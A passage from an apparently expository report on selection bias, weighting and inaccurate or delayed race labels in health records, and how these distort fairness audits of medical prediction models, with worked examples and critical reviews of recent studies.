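xCI(a, b) = P(Rᵢ > Rⱼ | Tᵢ < Tⱼ, patient i in group a, patient j in group b),

where R is the predicted risk and T the time of the event. If xCI(a, b) is much higher than xCI(b, a), the model recognises patients in group a who need help sooner, but often ranks equally urgent patients in group b too low. Comparing the ordinary index within each group would miss this.

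A pair is usable only if both patients were still under observation when the first event happened, at time t. Its weight is therefore 1/[K_a(t) × K_b(t)], where K is the probability of still being under observation at t, estimated separately for each group. If 80% of group A and 50% of group B remain at six months, a pair with one patient from each group has a weight of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and a pair from B has a weight of 4. The comparison has to end while both groups still have patients under observation.

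Wang and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows if, within each group, leaving is unrelated to both the event time and the predicted risk. Hospital data will often violate this condition because, as with the readmission models, patients who get most of their care elsewhere tend to get low predicted risks. A natural extension would be to estimate K from each patient's characteristics instead of the group label alone.

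### Three biobanks weighted to a national population

A hospital can use its own records to estimate π(X) for patients who left. It has no records of people who never came, so for them it needs a survey or a census. Salvatore, Kundu and colleagues (2024), in *To weight or not to weight?*, built weights of this kind for biobanks, which store samples such as blood and link them to health records. They studied 244,071 people in All of Us, 401,167 in UK Biobank and 81,243 in the Michigan Genomics Initiative, which recruited mainly patients due to have anaesthesia.

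For the two American biobanks, they pooled the participants with respondents to the 2019 National Health Interview Survey, a random sample of US adults. If e(X) is the chance that a person in the pooled file comes from the biobank, then

P(in biobank | X) ≈ P(in survey | X) × e(X) / [1 − e(X)].

If the survey includes one in 10,000 people of a certain kind, and the pooled file has three biobank participants of that kind for every survey respondent, the biobank includes about three in 10,000 such people. Each of those participants then gets a weight of about 3,333. A simpler method, poststratification, calculates the weight by dividing a group's share of the population by its share of the biobank. The team capped the most extreme weights from both methods. For UK Biobank, they used existing weights based on the British census.

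The characteristics in X differed. For All of Us they included age, sex, race, income, education and access to care. For Michigan they included age, sex, race, body mass index and several illnesses, because these had influenced recruitment. The table shows what the first type of weight did:

| | US survey | All of Us, before and after | Michigan, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 51.7% | 62.2% → 54.5% | 53.8% → 51.4% |
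| White | 63.2% | 55.4% → 65.9% | 83.1% → 65.1% |
| Black | 11.8% | 18.5% → 14.6% | 6.1% → 11.1% |
| Hispanic | 16.5% | 18.9% → 13.5% | 2.7% → 6.4% |
| Asian | 5.9% | 2.7% → 2.9% | 3.7% → 11.4% |
| Obese | 31.2% | 42.5% → 41.5% | 42.3% → 28.4% |

Weighting moved most of the shares closer to the survey figures but pushed some past them. Michigan's share of Asian participants was too low before weighting and nearly twice the survey figure afterwards. The obesity figures illustrate that weights correct only for the variables used to build them. Body mass index was included in the Michigan weights but not in the All of Us weights, which hardly changed that cohort's excess of obese participants.

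Weighting changed how common diseases appeared to be. For the typical diagnosis, the weighted rate was 0.82 times the unweighted rate in All of Us, 0.61 times in Michigan and 1.06 times in UK Biobank. The recorded rate of major depression in Michigan fell by 24 percentage points. These changes are plausible because Michigan recruited people who were already patients and UK Biobank's volunteers tend to be healthier than average, but the study had no true rates to check them against. Weighting also can't add diagnoses that are missing from a person's record. Even after weighting, the typical diagnosis was more than three times as common in the American biobanks as in UK Biobank, whose data contain far fewer encounters per person.

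For one estimate there was an outside benchmark. Women get colorectal cancer less often than men, and cancer registries put the odds ratio at about 0.66 to 0.76. These are the age-adjusted results, converted from the log-odds in the paper:

| | Unweighted | Survey-based or census-based weights | Poststratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Us | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) | 0.92 (0.83–1.02) |
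| Michigan | 0.85 (0.78–0.92) | 0.80 (0.66–0.99) | 0.71 (0.53–0.95) |
| UK Biobank | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) | 0.67 (0.63–0.72) | – |

Weighting helped in Michigan, made no real difference in UK Biobank, where the estimate was already right, and moved the All of Us estimate slightly further from the benchmark. Salvatore and colleagues suspect that the relationship differs by race in All of Us, and they recommend analyzing each group separately in such cases. They count the Michigan result as an improvement partly because the weighted interval overlaps the benchmark. This overlap is weak evidence compared with the shift in the estimate itself, because weighting made the interval about two and a half times as wide, and an unweighted interval that wide would also have overlapped the benchmark.

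The team also searched for diagnoses associated with colorectal cancer and concluded that weights are not crucial for such searches. The five strongest associations across all three biobanks were the same with and without weights. But in the Michigan data alone, only three of the nine unweighted findings remained after weighting, and 23 new ones appeared. *Inclusion bias affects common variant discovery and replication*, a study of a biobank at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), gives a stronger reason to use weights. Patients who received primary care at UCLA had more than eight times the odds of joining the biobank. With weights based on the chance of enrolment, the researchers replicated 54% more known links between genetic variants and disease. They also had the health records of non-participants, so they could model enrolment in much more detail than a national survey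 allows. These weights correct for which UCLA patients joined the biobank, but not for who becomes a UCLA patient.

### Weights combined with imputation

Some people in a biobank also have missing values in their records. Salvatore, Kundu and colleagues, in *Reducing Information and Selection Bias in EHR-Linked Biobanks via Genetics-Informed Multiple Imputation*, tried to correct for selection bias and missing data together. Multiple imputation fills in each missing value several times with different plausible values, repeats the analysis for each version and pools the results. To improve the imputed values, the team added polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait from many genetic variants.

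They simulated 1,000 populations of 100,000 people and estimated how strongly body mass index predicts blood glucose. Older and heavier people and those with higher glucose were more likely to enter the sample, and about a quarter of the values were then deleted. In samples of 10,000 with values missing at random, the weighted analysis had these errors:

| Treatment of blanks | Average bias | How often the 95% interval held the truth |
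|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete records | 10.3% | 78% |
| Impute | 4.5% | 88% |
| Impute with genetic scores | 3.8% | 88% |

Most of the gain came from ordinary imputation. Without weights, every method had a bias of at least 21%, and imputation could be worse than dropping the incomplete records because it filled in missing values from an unrepresentative sample. When both body mass index and glucose were missing not at random, even the best combination had a bias of 23%. These results also overstate how well weighting would work in practice, because the researchers used the exact selection probabilities, which no hospital has.

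With real Michigan data, they had to estimate the weights. Among 42,999 White patients, each extra point of body mass index was associated with 0.288 mg/dL more glucose before any correction, 0.324 after weighting, and 0.338 after weighting and imputation with genetic scores. The benchmark was 0.376 to 0.423, so both corrections together left more than half of the gap between the uncorrected estimate and the middle of that range. The benchmark is also uncertain, because it comes from weighted All of Us data, where weighting had failed to correct the colorectal cancer estimate.

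### What weights do to an audit of a small group

In a fairness audit, the weighted true positive rate for group B is

(sum of weights of flagged patients in B with the outcome) / (sum of weights of all patients in B with the outcome).

If everyone in a group has the same weight, the weight cancels out of that group's error rate. Weighting a database so that its racial groups match the census therefore changes the overall error rate but not the error rate of any racial group. To correct a comparison between groups, the weights have to vary within each group, for example by income, insurance or illness.

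Whether this is enough depends on why people entered the database. Suppose the true risk is 20% in both groups, but in group B people with the outcome are twice as likely to enter. The risk in B's data is then 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. A model that fits the data well will predict 33% for B, pass its calibration check and overstate B's true risk by 13 points. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out which patterns of selection cause this kind of error. If selection depends only on the model's inputs or only on the group, an ideal model that uses group as an input stays calibrated in the full population. If selection depends only on the outcome, the predictions are wrong, but a given prediction still corresponds to the same true risk in every group. If it depends on the outcome together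 with the group or the inputs, the same prediction can also correspond to different true risks in different groups.

Pfohl and colleagues also use weights to check whether a model's error rates differ between groups simply because the groups' risks differ, as in the kidney study. An auditor can weight the whole population to match one group's mix of ages and illnesses, then compare the model's performance in the weighted population with its performance in that group. If the gap disappears after weighting, the mix may explain it. The team warns that a bad model can also pass this test, so the test should accompany the ordinary audit.

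Every use of unequal weights costs precision. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

and the ratio of the real sample size to this number is the design effect. In the heart failure example, n_eff is 200²/375, or 107, so the 120 patients with follow-up lost little. Now take a small group with 40 cases. The model caught 27 of the 36 cases with a weight of 1, and 2 of the 4 with a weight of 10:

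| | Unweighted | Weighted | Weights capped at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 73% | 62% | 67% |
| Effective number of cases | 40 | 13 | 27 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 59–86% | 36–88% | 50–85% |

If the model had detected one more of the four heavily weighted patients, the weighted rate would have been 75%. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but brings back part of the bias, because it reduces the weight of the patients who represent the people the database mostly lacks. An auditor should report both the capped and uncapped results, and the effective number of cases in each group.

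Real studies can lose just as much precision. Judging by the wider intervals in the colorectal cancer analysis, the 244,071 participants in All of Us gave about as much information after weighting as 46,000 would have without it. In the Michigan glucose study, weighting moved the estimate for White patients by 0.036. The weighted interval for the 2,297 Black patients ran from 0.086 to 0.317, which is too wide to detect a bias of that size among them.

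### Declining to predict for unfamiliar patients

If some patients are too unlike the training data for any weight to help, a system can withhold predictions for them. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to do this. The first, T-Net, uses two neural networks. One is trained on all patients to predict who was in the study and who was left out, for example because they were lost to follow-up. The other is trained only on the study patients to predict the outcome. If the first network classifies a new patient as similar to the study patients, the second predicts their risk. Otherwise, the system refers them to a clinician. The second method, MT-Net, does both tasks with one network whose early layers are shared, which helps when data are scarce.

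The team tested both methods on synthetic data and on two real datasets, a US telephone survey with 70,692 responses about diabetes and 20,352 Mexican COVID-19 records. They artificially removed the outcomes of 5% to 40% of patients, so they could still check predictions for these excluded patients. For existing correction methods, including two that reweight the data, the average AUROC was 43 to 56 points lower for excluded than for included patients in the synthetic data, 15 to 33 points lower in the diabetes data and 5 to 8 points lower in the COVID-19 data. T-Net's AUROC stayed within 0.005 of an ideal benchmark in both real datasets.

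However, the comparison is uneven because the researchers scored the older methods on every patient but T-Net only on the patients it accepted. T-Net uses the same outcome network as the uncorrected model, so its better score comes from leaving out the hard patients. The benchmark is also that network, scored only on patients who truly resembled the study population, so T-Net will come close to the benchmark whenever it identifies those patients correctly.

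The tests were also unusually hard for weighting methods. In the synthetic data, nearly every kind of patient was either always included or always excluded, which violates positivity. The selection rule also made a false pattern hold for almost all included patients and almost no excluded ones. In the real datasets, the inclusion formula gave a patient one standard deviation below the average only a 1.8% chance of inclusion, or a weight of about 56. The experiments are good evidence that reweighting can fail badly under extreme selection, but weaker evidence about how it performs under moderate selection.

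Chauhan and colleagues recognise that the patients their system makes no prediction for may belong to marginalised groups, but argue that referring them to a clinician is better than making a harmful prediction. This is reasonable if the clinician would otherwise have decided alone. But if patients get extra follow-up when the model flags them, those without a prediction may get none. Suppose the model makes predictions for 90% of cases in group A and 60% in group B, and detects 70% of those cases in both groups. An audit of its predictions would find no gap, even though the model has detected 63% of all cases in A and 42% in B. The audit should therefore include the share of patients in each group who received no prediction. T-Net also needs the characteristics of excluded patients, so it can learn to recognise people who left the hospital but not those who never came, because it has no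 examples of them.

### A bound on how much worse a model could be

A hospital can instead estimate how badly the model could perform in the full population. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) assumes that the hospital knows some causes of selection, such as age and insurance, and has data on them for individuals in the target population. For everything else, the hospital needs only the target population's averages and variances.

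Call the known causes U₁ and the remaining ones U₂. The model's average error in the target population is at most

the hospital average of w × φ × error,

where w is an ordinary weight for U₁, its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the hospital data. The second factor handles U₂:

φ = (highest value over all u₂ of P(x, y | u₂, U₁)) / P(x, y | U₁),

with both probabilities taken from the hospital data, and x and y the patient's inputs and outcome. The proof is short. Nobody knows how common each value of U₂ is in the target population given U₁, so the true correction involves an unknown average over those values. An average can't exceed its highest member, so replacing it with the maximum gives an upper limit.

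For example, suppose only employment affects selection, and the hospital doesn't know how many people in its target population have jobs. Hard cases, with an error of 0.5, make up 10% of its employed patients and 30% of its unemployed ones. Easy cases have an error of 0.1. If three-quarters of the hospital's patients have jobs, the average error is 0.16. The bound uses the highest share of each type in either group, 30% hard and 90% easy, which gives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.24. Even if nobody in the population had a job, the real error would be only 0.22. The bound is higher because the two shares it uses add up to 120%.

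To find the remaining causes of selection, the method searches for weights that make the hospital data match the target averages, and keeps the variables that those weights clearly depend on. The bound holds only if the known and discovered causes together account for selection and, as with weighting, every kind of person in the population also appears in the hospital data.

Liu and colleagues treated 255,612 All of Us participants as a complete population, simulated selection from it and compared the bound with the true error. The bound was at least as high as the true error in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the estimate from weighting on the known causes alone. This comparison favours the bound, because weighting is meant to estimate the error itself, not an upper limit. On average, the bound exceeded the true error by 0.06 in log loss, an error score on which predicting 50% for everyone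 gives 0.69. With small samples, the bound could be too low. Its weights also had an average design effect of 26, so 1,000 patients would carry about as much information as 38 unweighted patients.

The team then used MIMIC-IV as the hospital data and All of Us as the target. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound was close to the error they measured in All of Us. For hospital deaths, they had no true figure to compare with the bound. The team calls All of Us nationally representative, but 62% of the participants in the biobank study were women, and all of them had volunteered. The test therefore supports the bound for a move from MIMIC-IV to All of Us, but not to the whole country.

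The method doesn't yet give separate bounds for subgroups, which the team leaves to future work. An auditor would also need a lower bound for each group, because a model whose error is at most 0.4 in group A and at most 0.5 in group B could still be worse for A.

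## Who is in the unknown group: primary care records linked to the US census

A fairness audit by race needs a race label for every patient, and weighting can't supply one. An auditor can count the patients whose label is blank but can't tell from the records what race they are, or which of the other labels are wrong. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) examined both problems in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health*. For 5.86 million Americans, they compared the race in the patient's medical record with the race that the patient, or someone in the household, had given the US Census Bureau.

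### How the Census Bureau matched the records

The medical records come from the American Family Cohort, a primary care research database. Stanford University builds it in the OMOP format from a registry that the American Board of Family Medicine set up to help small practices report the quality of their care to Medicare and Medicaid. *American Family Cohort, a data resource description* (Balraj, Vala and colleagues, 2023) reports 7.5 million patients and about 90 million encounters. About 93% of the patients had a diagnosis code, compared with 67% in Stanford's own hospital warehouse in 2020. But 27.1% had no reported race and 35.7% had no reported ethnicity.

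Ouyang and colleagues used records from 1,290 practices from 2010 to 2021. The Census Bureau matched patients to its own reference file by social security number, name, date of birth, sex and address. It then replaced these details with an anonymous key that it also uses for the same person's census and survey records. The matching did not use race, so it did not favour patients whose race was recorded the same way in both sources.

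The bureau found a key for 97.7% of patients. Of these, 93.9% had a usable answer about race and ethnicity in the 2000, 2010 or 2020 census or in the bureau's annual American Community Survey. The team preferred census answers to survey answers and newer answers to older ones, and it left out answers the bureau had imputed.

About 8% of patients were lost during linkage. People who never answered a census may also be less likely to answer a clinic's questions, so the true share of patients with no race recorded could be higher than the study found. An earlier check of the same matching process found little difference between racial groups in the share who received a linkage key. But it used the race in the medical record, so it provides little evidence about patients whose record had no race.

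### The federal categories

To compare the two sources, Ouyang and colleagues sorted every answer into the race and ethnicity categories that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets for federal data. The Data Foundation's *FACT SHEET* explains that OMB first issued these in 1977 and made people's own answers the standard. In 1997, OMB split "Asian and Pacific Islander" into two categories and let people choose more than one race. Under the 1997 rules, Hispanic ethnicity is a separate question. The team counted anyone with Hispanic ethnicity as Hispanic and divided everyone else into six groups: White, Black, American Indian and Alaska Native, Asian, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, and multiracial.

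Any scheme that groups people into broad racial and ethnic categories loses detail. *Information Loss in Harmonizing Granular Race and Ethnicity Data* describes a health study that let its 1,211 participants choose labels such as "Caribbean". Under the federal categories, 28% of the participants would count only as "more than one race".

OMB (2024) revised the standards again, merging race and ethnicity into one question and adding a Middle Eastern or North African category for people whom the 1997 rules count as White. Agencies have until 2029 to comply, and OMB (2026) has postponed the deadline for their plans to March 2027. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026), the bureau will keep the 1997 categories in its 2027 survey. If a clinic adopts the new form first, a patient of Lebanese descent could be correctly recorded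 as Middle Eastern at the clinic and as White in the survey. Wang (2026), in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, reports a proposal to stop asking about race in the census, which would remove the best source of comparison for later studies.

### Who has no label, and who has a different one

Of the linked patients, 19.3% had no race or ethnicity in their medical record. This is lower than the 2023 figures, probably in part because a patient with either a race or an ethnicity on record could now count as labelled. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows what the practices had recorded for patients in three of the census groups. The Census Bureau adds a little random noise to such counts to protect privacy.

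| | White | Asian | Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with this census label | 4.25 million | 186,180 | 6,760 |
| No label in the EHR | 17.7% | 35.2% | 39.1% |
| A different label in the EHR | 1.4% | 9.0% | 26.3% |
| The same label in the EHR | 80.9% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Here and below, "Pacific Islander" includes Native Hawaiians.

White patients were the least likely to lack a label, but they are so numerous that they still make up two-thirds of the unknown group. Asian patients are 5.8% of the unknown group and 2.6% of labeled patients, so a team that assigned race to the unknown patients in the same proportions as the labeled patients would put fewer than half as many in the Asian group as belong there. The 5.8% share also makes it less likely that missing labels explain the shortage of Asian patients in Epic Cosmos.

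Among the 4.72 million patients with a label in both sources, the labels conflicted for 8.0%. The paper's abstract gives this as the rate for all 5.86 million patients, but the rate for that group is 6.5%. Many of the conflicts are partial. For example, the study counts a conflict if a doctor recorded only "Asian" and the patient told the census "Asian and White". Counting such cases as matches lowers the rate from 8.0% to 5.4%.

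Practices recorded two-thirds of the patients with conflicting labels as White. The published totals imply that at least three-quarters of these patients are Hispanic or multiracial in the census data. The practices' labels therefore make the patients look less diverse than they are. Among patients with a practice label, 21.9% are non-White according to the practice and about 26% according to the census. Including the unknown patients raises the census figure to 27.4%. Wrong or incomplete labels account for roughly three times as much of the gap between 21.9% and 27.4% as missing labels do.

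Labels for small groups are especially unreliable. Practices recorded about 12,700 patients as Pacific Islanders, nearly twice as many as the census data did. Only 18% of these patients had the same label in the census data, compared with over 90% of those whom practices recorded as White or Asian. Some of the mismatches are probably multiracial people whose record shows only one race, but rare recording errors could also explain many of them. If staff chose "Pacific Islander" by mistake for one White patient in 500, they would add about 7,000 people to a group that has fewer than 7,000 members by the census labels.

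### How race gets into the record

Staff do not always ask about race and ethnicity before recording them. *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* describes a children's emergency department where the computer requires an entry for both. If there is no entry from an earlier visit, registration staff either ask the parent or enter what they observe. Making the field compulsory can therefore lead staff to guess where they would otherwise have left it blank, and people using the database cannot tell those guesses from parents' answers.

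*Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared the records of three children's health systems with the answers of 4,333 parents. Even under the study's most lenient matching rules, one system had the wrong race for about one child in five, and the other two for about one in nine. Only 2% to 10% of the children had no race on record, so checking only for missing values would have made the data look good. In the American Family Cohort, the labels conflict more often for children (13%) than for people aged 65 or over (5%).

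Some errors come from the form used to record race. Of the patients with a single race in their medical record and several in the census data, 86% came from practices that had over 1,000 patients and recorded none as multiracial. Among patients with race recorded in both sources, 2.7% are multiracial according to the census data, so a typical practice of 1,000 should have about 27. If multiracial patients were spread evenly across practices, the chance of a practice that size having none would be about one in 500 billion. They are not spread evenly, but it still seems much more likely that these practices could not record a second race than that they had no multiracial patients.

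The OMOP format may be a cause as well as the practice's form, since it has a single slot for race. In the 2023 description of the American Family Cohort, the rows for single races, "some other race" and unreported race add up exactly to the total number of patients, so anyone who gave two races must be in one of those rows, possibly among the unreported. Ouyang and colleagues checked samples of the original entries against the final groups and found that they generally agreed, which makes a large translation error less likely.

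Medical records can fail to identify Hispanic patients in a similar way. About 136,000 patients were recorded as Hispanic in the census data but not in their medical records, and 28% of them came from ten practices. The team suspects that some practices have no option for recording Hispanic ethnicity. This clustering fits that explanation, but it is hard to say how unusual the ten practices are without knowing how many Hispanic patients each one has.

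Missing and conflicting labels were both more common in practices with a higher share of non-White patients. A practice's size did not predict its share of either, and practices with few missing labels did not have noticeably fewer conflicting ones.

Pooling data from many institutions adds other kinds of unknown patients. *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity* found that "No matching concept" was one of the three largest race categories in N3C, the national COVID-19 database. American Indian and Alaska Native patients were also not visible in the database, because the National Institutes of Health had asked for their records to be obscured.

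### Why the diabetes gap grows from 1.4 to 5.5 points

Ouyang and colleagues then calculated how common recorded type 2 diabetes diagnoses were in each group, first using the practices' labels and then the census labels. Both calculations used diagnoses from the medical records.

| | Pacific Islander | White | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practices' labels | 13.7% | 12.4% | 1.4 points (−0.3 to 3.0) |
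| Census labels | 17.0% | 11.5% | 5.5 points (3.0 to 7.9) |

The difference between the two groups is large and clear with the census labels, but a researcher using the medical records alone could not be confident that it existed.

The change for Pacific Islanders comes mostly from patients whose labels conflict. These are the relevant groups, with the approximate rates worked out from the published ones:

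| Patients | Number | Type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Islander in both sources | 2,340 | over 20% |
| Pacific Islander in the EHR only | 10,380 | about 12% |
| Pacific Islander in the census, another label in the EHR | 1,780 | at most about 19% |
| Pacific Islander in the census, no label in the EHR | 2,640 | 13.0% |
| White in the census, no label in the EHR | 752,820 | 7.1% |

Most patients whom practices recorded as Pacific Islander are in the second row, and they have diabetes about as often as White patients do. They bring the recorded group's overall rate below the high rate in the first row.

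The White rate, by contrast, falls to 11.5% only because the census labels add three-quarters of a million patients with no label in their medical record, whose rate is 7.1%. White patients with some label in their record have a rate of about 12.4% whichever source supplies the label.

Ouyang and colleagues write that the unlabelled patients contribute to the wider gap, but whether they do depends on the order of the calculation. If an analyst keeps the practices' labels and adds the unlabelled patients, the gap grows from 1.4 points to about 2.1, and replacing the conflicting labels then raises it to 5.5. If the analyst replaces the conflicting labels first, the gap rises to about 7.1 points, and adding the unlabelled patients then lowers it to 5.5. Replacing the conflicting labels has the larger effect in either order, so a hospital that filled in only the missing labels would still miss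 most of the difference.

The low rate among unlabelled patients doesn't prove that they are healthier. The study counted anyone whose record had ever included the diagnosis, and a patient who visited once had few chances to get either a diagnosis or a race label. The unlabelled patients are also somewhat younger than those whose labels agree. The team stresses that its rates reflect how people use care as well as how common a disease is.

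Census labels can widen a gap or raise a rate, but they lowered the rate of rhinitis among Pacific Islanders by 4.8 points and the rates of high blood pressure and lipid disorders among Hispanic patients by nearly 4 points each.

### Why the census is not the truth either

When a patient's census and practice labels differ, either could be wrong, because the Census Bureau's own data sometimes contain different labels for the same person. Labels differed for 5.1% of the 270,230 people who answered both the 2020 census and a recent American Community Survey, and for 7.2% of the 4.84 million who answered more than one census from 2000 to 2020. *America's Churning Races* (2014) found a similar rate, about 6%, between the 2000 and 2010 censuses.

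One member of a household usually answers the census for everyone, and may choose a different label for another member than that person would. People also change their own answers. According to *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, only 40% of those who gave several races in the 2000 census did so again in a follow-up survey.

The Census Bureau also changes some answers. In the 2020 census, 10.2% of Americans were counted as multiracial, up from 3.4% in the bureau's survey a year earlier. Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, argue that most of this increase was an illusion. The 2020 form asked people to write in their origins, and an algorithm used these to reclassify some of them. For example, it counted people as multiracial if they ticked only "White" but listed Cherokee among several origins. Listing a Latin American origin led it to count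 people as Hispanic even if they had said they were not.

Hispanic and multiracial people are also the two largest groups among the patients with conflicting labels, so in some of these cases the practice's label may be the one the patient would choose. But reclassification can't explain all of the missing multiracial patients, because about 2% of Americans marked more than one race in 2000, long before the algorithm, while the practices recorded about 0.04% of their labelled patients as multiracial.

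Ouyang and colleagues suggest that perhaps 3 percentage points of the 8.0% come from forms and procedures, and 5 from real changes in how people identify. They reason that the 5.4% conflict rate after allowing for partial matches is close to the 5.1% rate within the bureau's data. But the 5.1% counts partial matches as conflicts, so the two figures aren't comparable. They also accept that the two kinds of disagreement may hardly overlap, and I would not rely on the split.

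A similar linkage for a single health system, listed on the Census Bureau's *Partnership* page for the University of North Carolina, supports the broad pattern. Ouyang and colleagues report that it also showed high agreement for Black, White and Hispanic patients and much lower agreement for other groups.

### What this means for a model audit

The study measured disease rates and did not test a model, but its counts show how much of a performance gap an audit could miss. Suppose that the census labels are correct and that a model misses 50% of diabetes cases among Pacific Islanders and 30% among everyone else. Among the patients whom practices recorded as Pacific Islanders, about 470 cases were in people with the same census label and about 1,270 were in people with other census labels. The model would miss about 35% of these cases, so an audit using practice records would find a gap of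 about 5 points instead of the true 20.

Missing race labels can also hide a racial gap in a model's performance. Suppose a model catches 70% of cases among labelled patients and 50% among unlabelled ones, whatever their race, perhaps because unlabelled patients have thinner records. An audit of labelled patients would find no racial gap. But if disease were equally common in all these groups, the model would catch 66% of cases among White patients, 63% among Asian patients and 62% among Pacific Islanders, because the share of unlabelled patients differs by race. Reporting "unknown" as a separate row would show that the model works worse for unlabelled patients, but not that this affects some racial groups more than others.

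A group's disease rate can change without changing a model's errors for that group. If a model predicts every patient's risk accurately, moving patients from one group to another changes the average prediction and the observed rate by the same amount, so the model stays calibrated in both groups. The diabetes results therefore don't show that any model is unfair to Pacific Islanders, or that an audit with census labels would find a larger gap than one with the practices' labels. Testing either claim would require running a model on the linked records and comparing its errors under both sets of labels.

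Few hospitals could link their own records to the census, because the linked data stay inside the Census Bureau's secure system. But any hospital can count the patients recorded as multiracial or Hispanic at each of its clinics. Ouyang and colleagues also suggest comparing each clinic's labels with guesses based on patients' names and addresses, which could reveal a clinic that records almost no Hispanic patients. If a large clinic records none, an auditor should repeat the audit without that clinic's labels before drawing conclusions about the model.

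## Race labels that arrive late, and labels guessed from names and records

Some patients whose race is unknown today will have a race label next year. Elena Marsh had no race on record in March and two in April, so an auditor would have counted her as unknown in a March copy of Northside's data but not in a May copy. Reporting delay is the time between the first date a database could have had a patient's race and the date the race appears there.

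This delay is invisible in most databases because a new entry replaces the blank. The American Family Cohort, the primary care database in the census comparison, keeps both by adding a new dated row whenever a practice's data change. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) used these dates to redo old assessments. They calculated each racial group's rates from one quarter's diagnoses and tests, using only the labels that had arrived by the end of that quarter. Then they repeated the calculation with the labels that arrived later. The patients and their illnesses stayed the same, so any change in the results came from the labels.

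### One quarter's figures, before and after the labels arrive

The team studied 5.3 million adults whose race eventually reached the database. They measured the delay in receiving each patient's race from when the patient's date of birth arrived or when their practice first sent race data for anyone, whichever was later. Over 73% of the patients had some delay, and more than half had a delay of at least 60 days. The dates show when information reached the organisation that supplies the data, so a clinic may have known a patient's race for months before an outside auditor could see it.

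The main replay covers 1.78 million patients in the first quarter of 2018. At the end of the quarter, 41% of them had no label. Gosciak and colleagues looked at three diagnoses (diabetes, high blood pressure and depression) and three procedures (depression screening, electrocardiograms and HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes). On average, the early rates were wrong by 2.15 percentage points, and they were nearly always too low. These are the approximate rates of HbA1c testing, worked out from the published errors:

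| Group | Labels at the end of the quarter | All labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| Hispanic | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 12.6% | 16.2% |
| White | 8.6% | 14.0% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 8.3% | 12.4% |

In the early figures, Asian and Pacific Islander patients have the highest testing rate. With all the labels, they come third.

Errors in the same direction partly cancel when an analyst compares two groups, so the gaps between groups were off by only about 1.1 points on average. But nobody could have predicted whether a gap would be understated or overstated. Early labels more often understated the gaps in depression, high blood pressure and electrocardiograms, and more often overstated the other three. In 14% of the electrocardiogram comparisons, the wrong group came out higher.

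The errors could be larger within a single state. In Arkansas, the early labels showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients. With the labels available three years later, the gap for the same quarter was more than 5 points, and the two confidence intervals did not overlap. At individual practices, 13.4% of the estimates were off by more than 10 points. Such errors are less surprising because some of the groups were tiny, and each patient in a group of ten accounts for 10 points, but a practice that acted on its early numbers would still have been misled.

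The early rates were too low because the patients whose labels came late were older and sicker. Their average age was 58.8, compared with 56.0 for patients without a delay, and 27% had high blood pressure, compared with 20%. They also visited almost twice as often, even though each visit is another chance to ask about race. Part of the reason is that a label counts as late only if the patient's record already existed without it, so people who came once mostly either had a label from the start or never got one. The study left out the roughly 900,000 patients who never had a usable label. The patients with a delay are therefore mostly people who came back, and such people tend to be sicker. The comparison shows that an early audit covers a healthier set of patients, but not that illness delays a label.

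The reason for the delays is less clear. Ignoring each patient's first update cut the share of patients with a delay by about 20 percentage points, and delays varied with the record software and with how the registry collected the data. Gosciak and colleagues doubt that patients' reluctance to answer caused much of the delay, because patients whose entry changed from "declined" or "unknown" to a race were about as likely to be White as other patients. This is weak evidence, since it describes the racial mix of reluctant patients, not their number. Delays mattered more for patients seen in early 2017 and very little for those seen in early 2019, so some of the problem may belong to the registry's early years.

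The study did not test a model. But a longer record usually gives a model more information, so an audit based on early labels could misestimate the model's accuracy, and the error could differ between groups whose labels arrive at different speeds.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

An auditor who can't wait can estimate each patient's race instead. The usual method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two census tables. One gives the racial mix of people with each common surname, and the other gives the share of each racial group that lives in each small area. The calculation is

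P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / (the same product added up over all races).

Here it is for Elena Marsh, with invented numbers and only three groups:

| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial mix of people called Marsh | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Members of the group living in her neighbourhood, per million | 2 | 1 | 55 |
| Product | 168 | 12 | 220 |
| Product divided by the total of 400 | 42% | 3% | 55% |

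Judging by her surname alone, she is almost certainly not Asian, but so many Asian people live in her neighbourhood that Asian becomes her most likely group. A common extension, BIFSG, also uses first names. If Elena is twice as common a name among White people as in the other two groups, the White product doubles, and her probabilities become 59% White, 2% Black and 39% Asian. Both versions split the probability between groups, and neither can show that she belongs to two.

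The method assumes that surname and place are unrelated within a racial group. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that broad categories break this assumption. For example, an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern US. The method also assumes that the census tables describe the hospital's patients, but selection into the database can make this false.

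To get a group's disease rate, the auditor can let each patient count towards every group in proportion to these probabilities:

weighted rate for group g = (sum of p over patients with the disease) / (sum of p over all patients),

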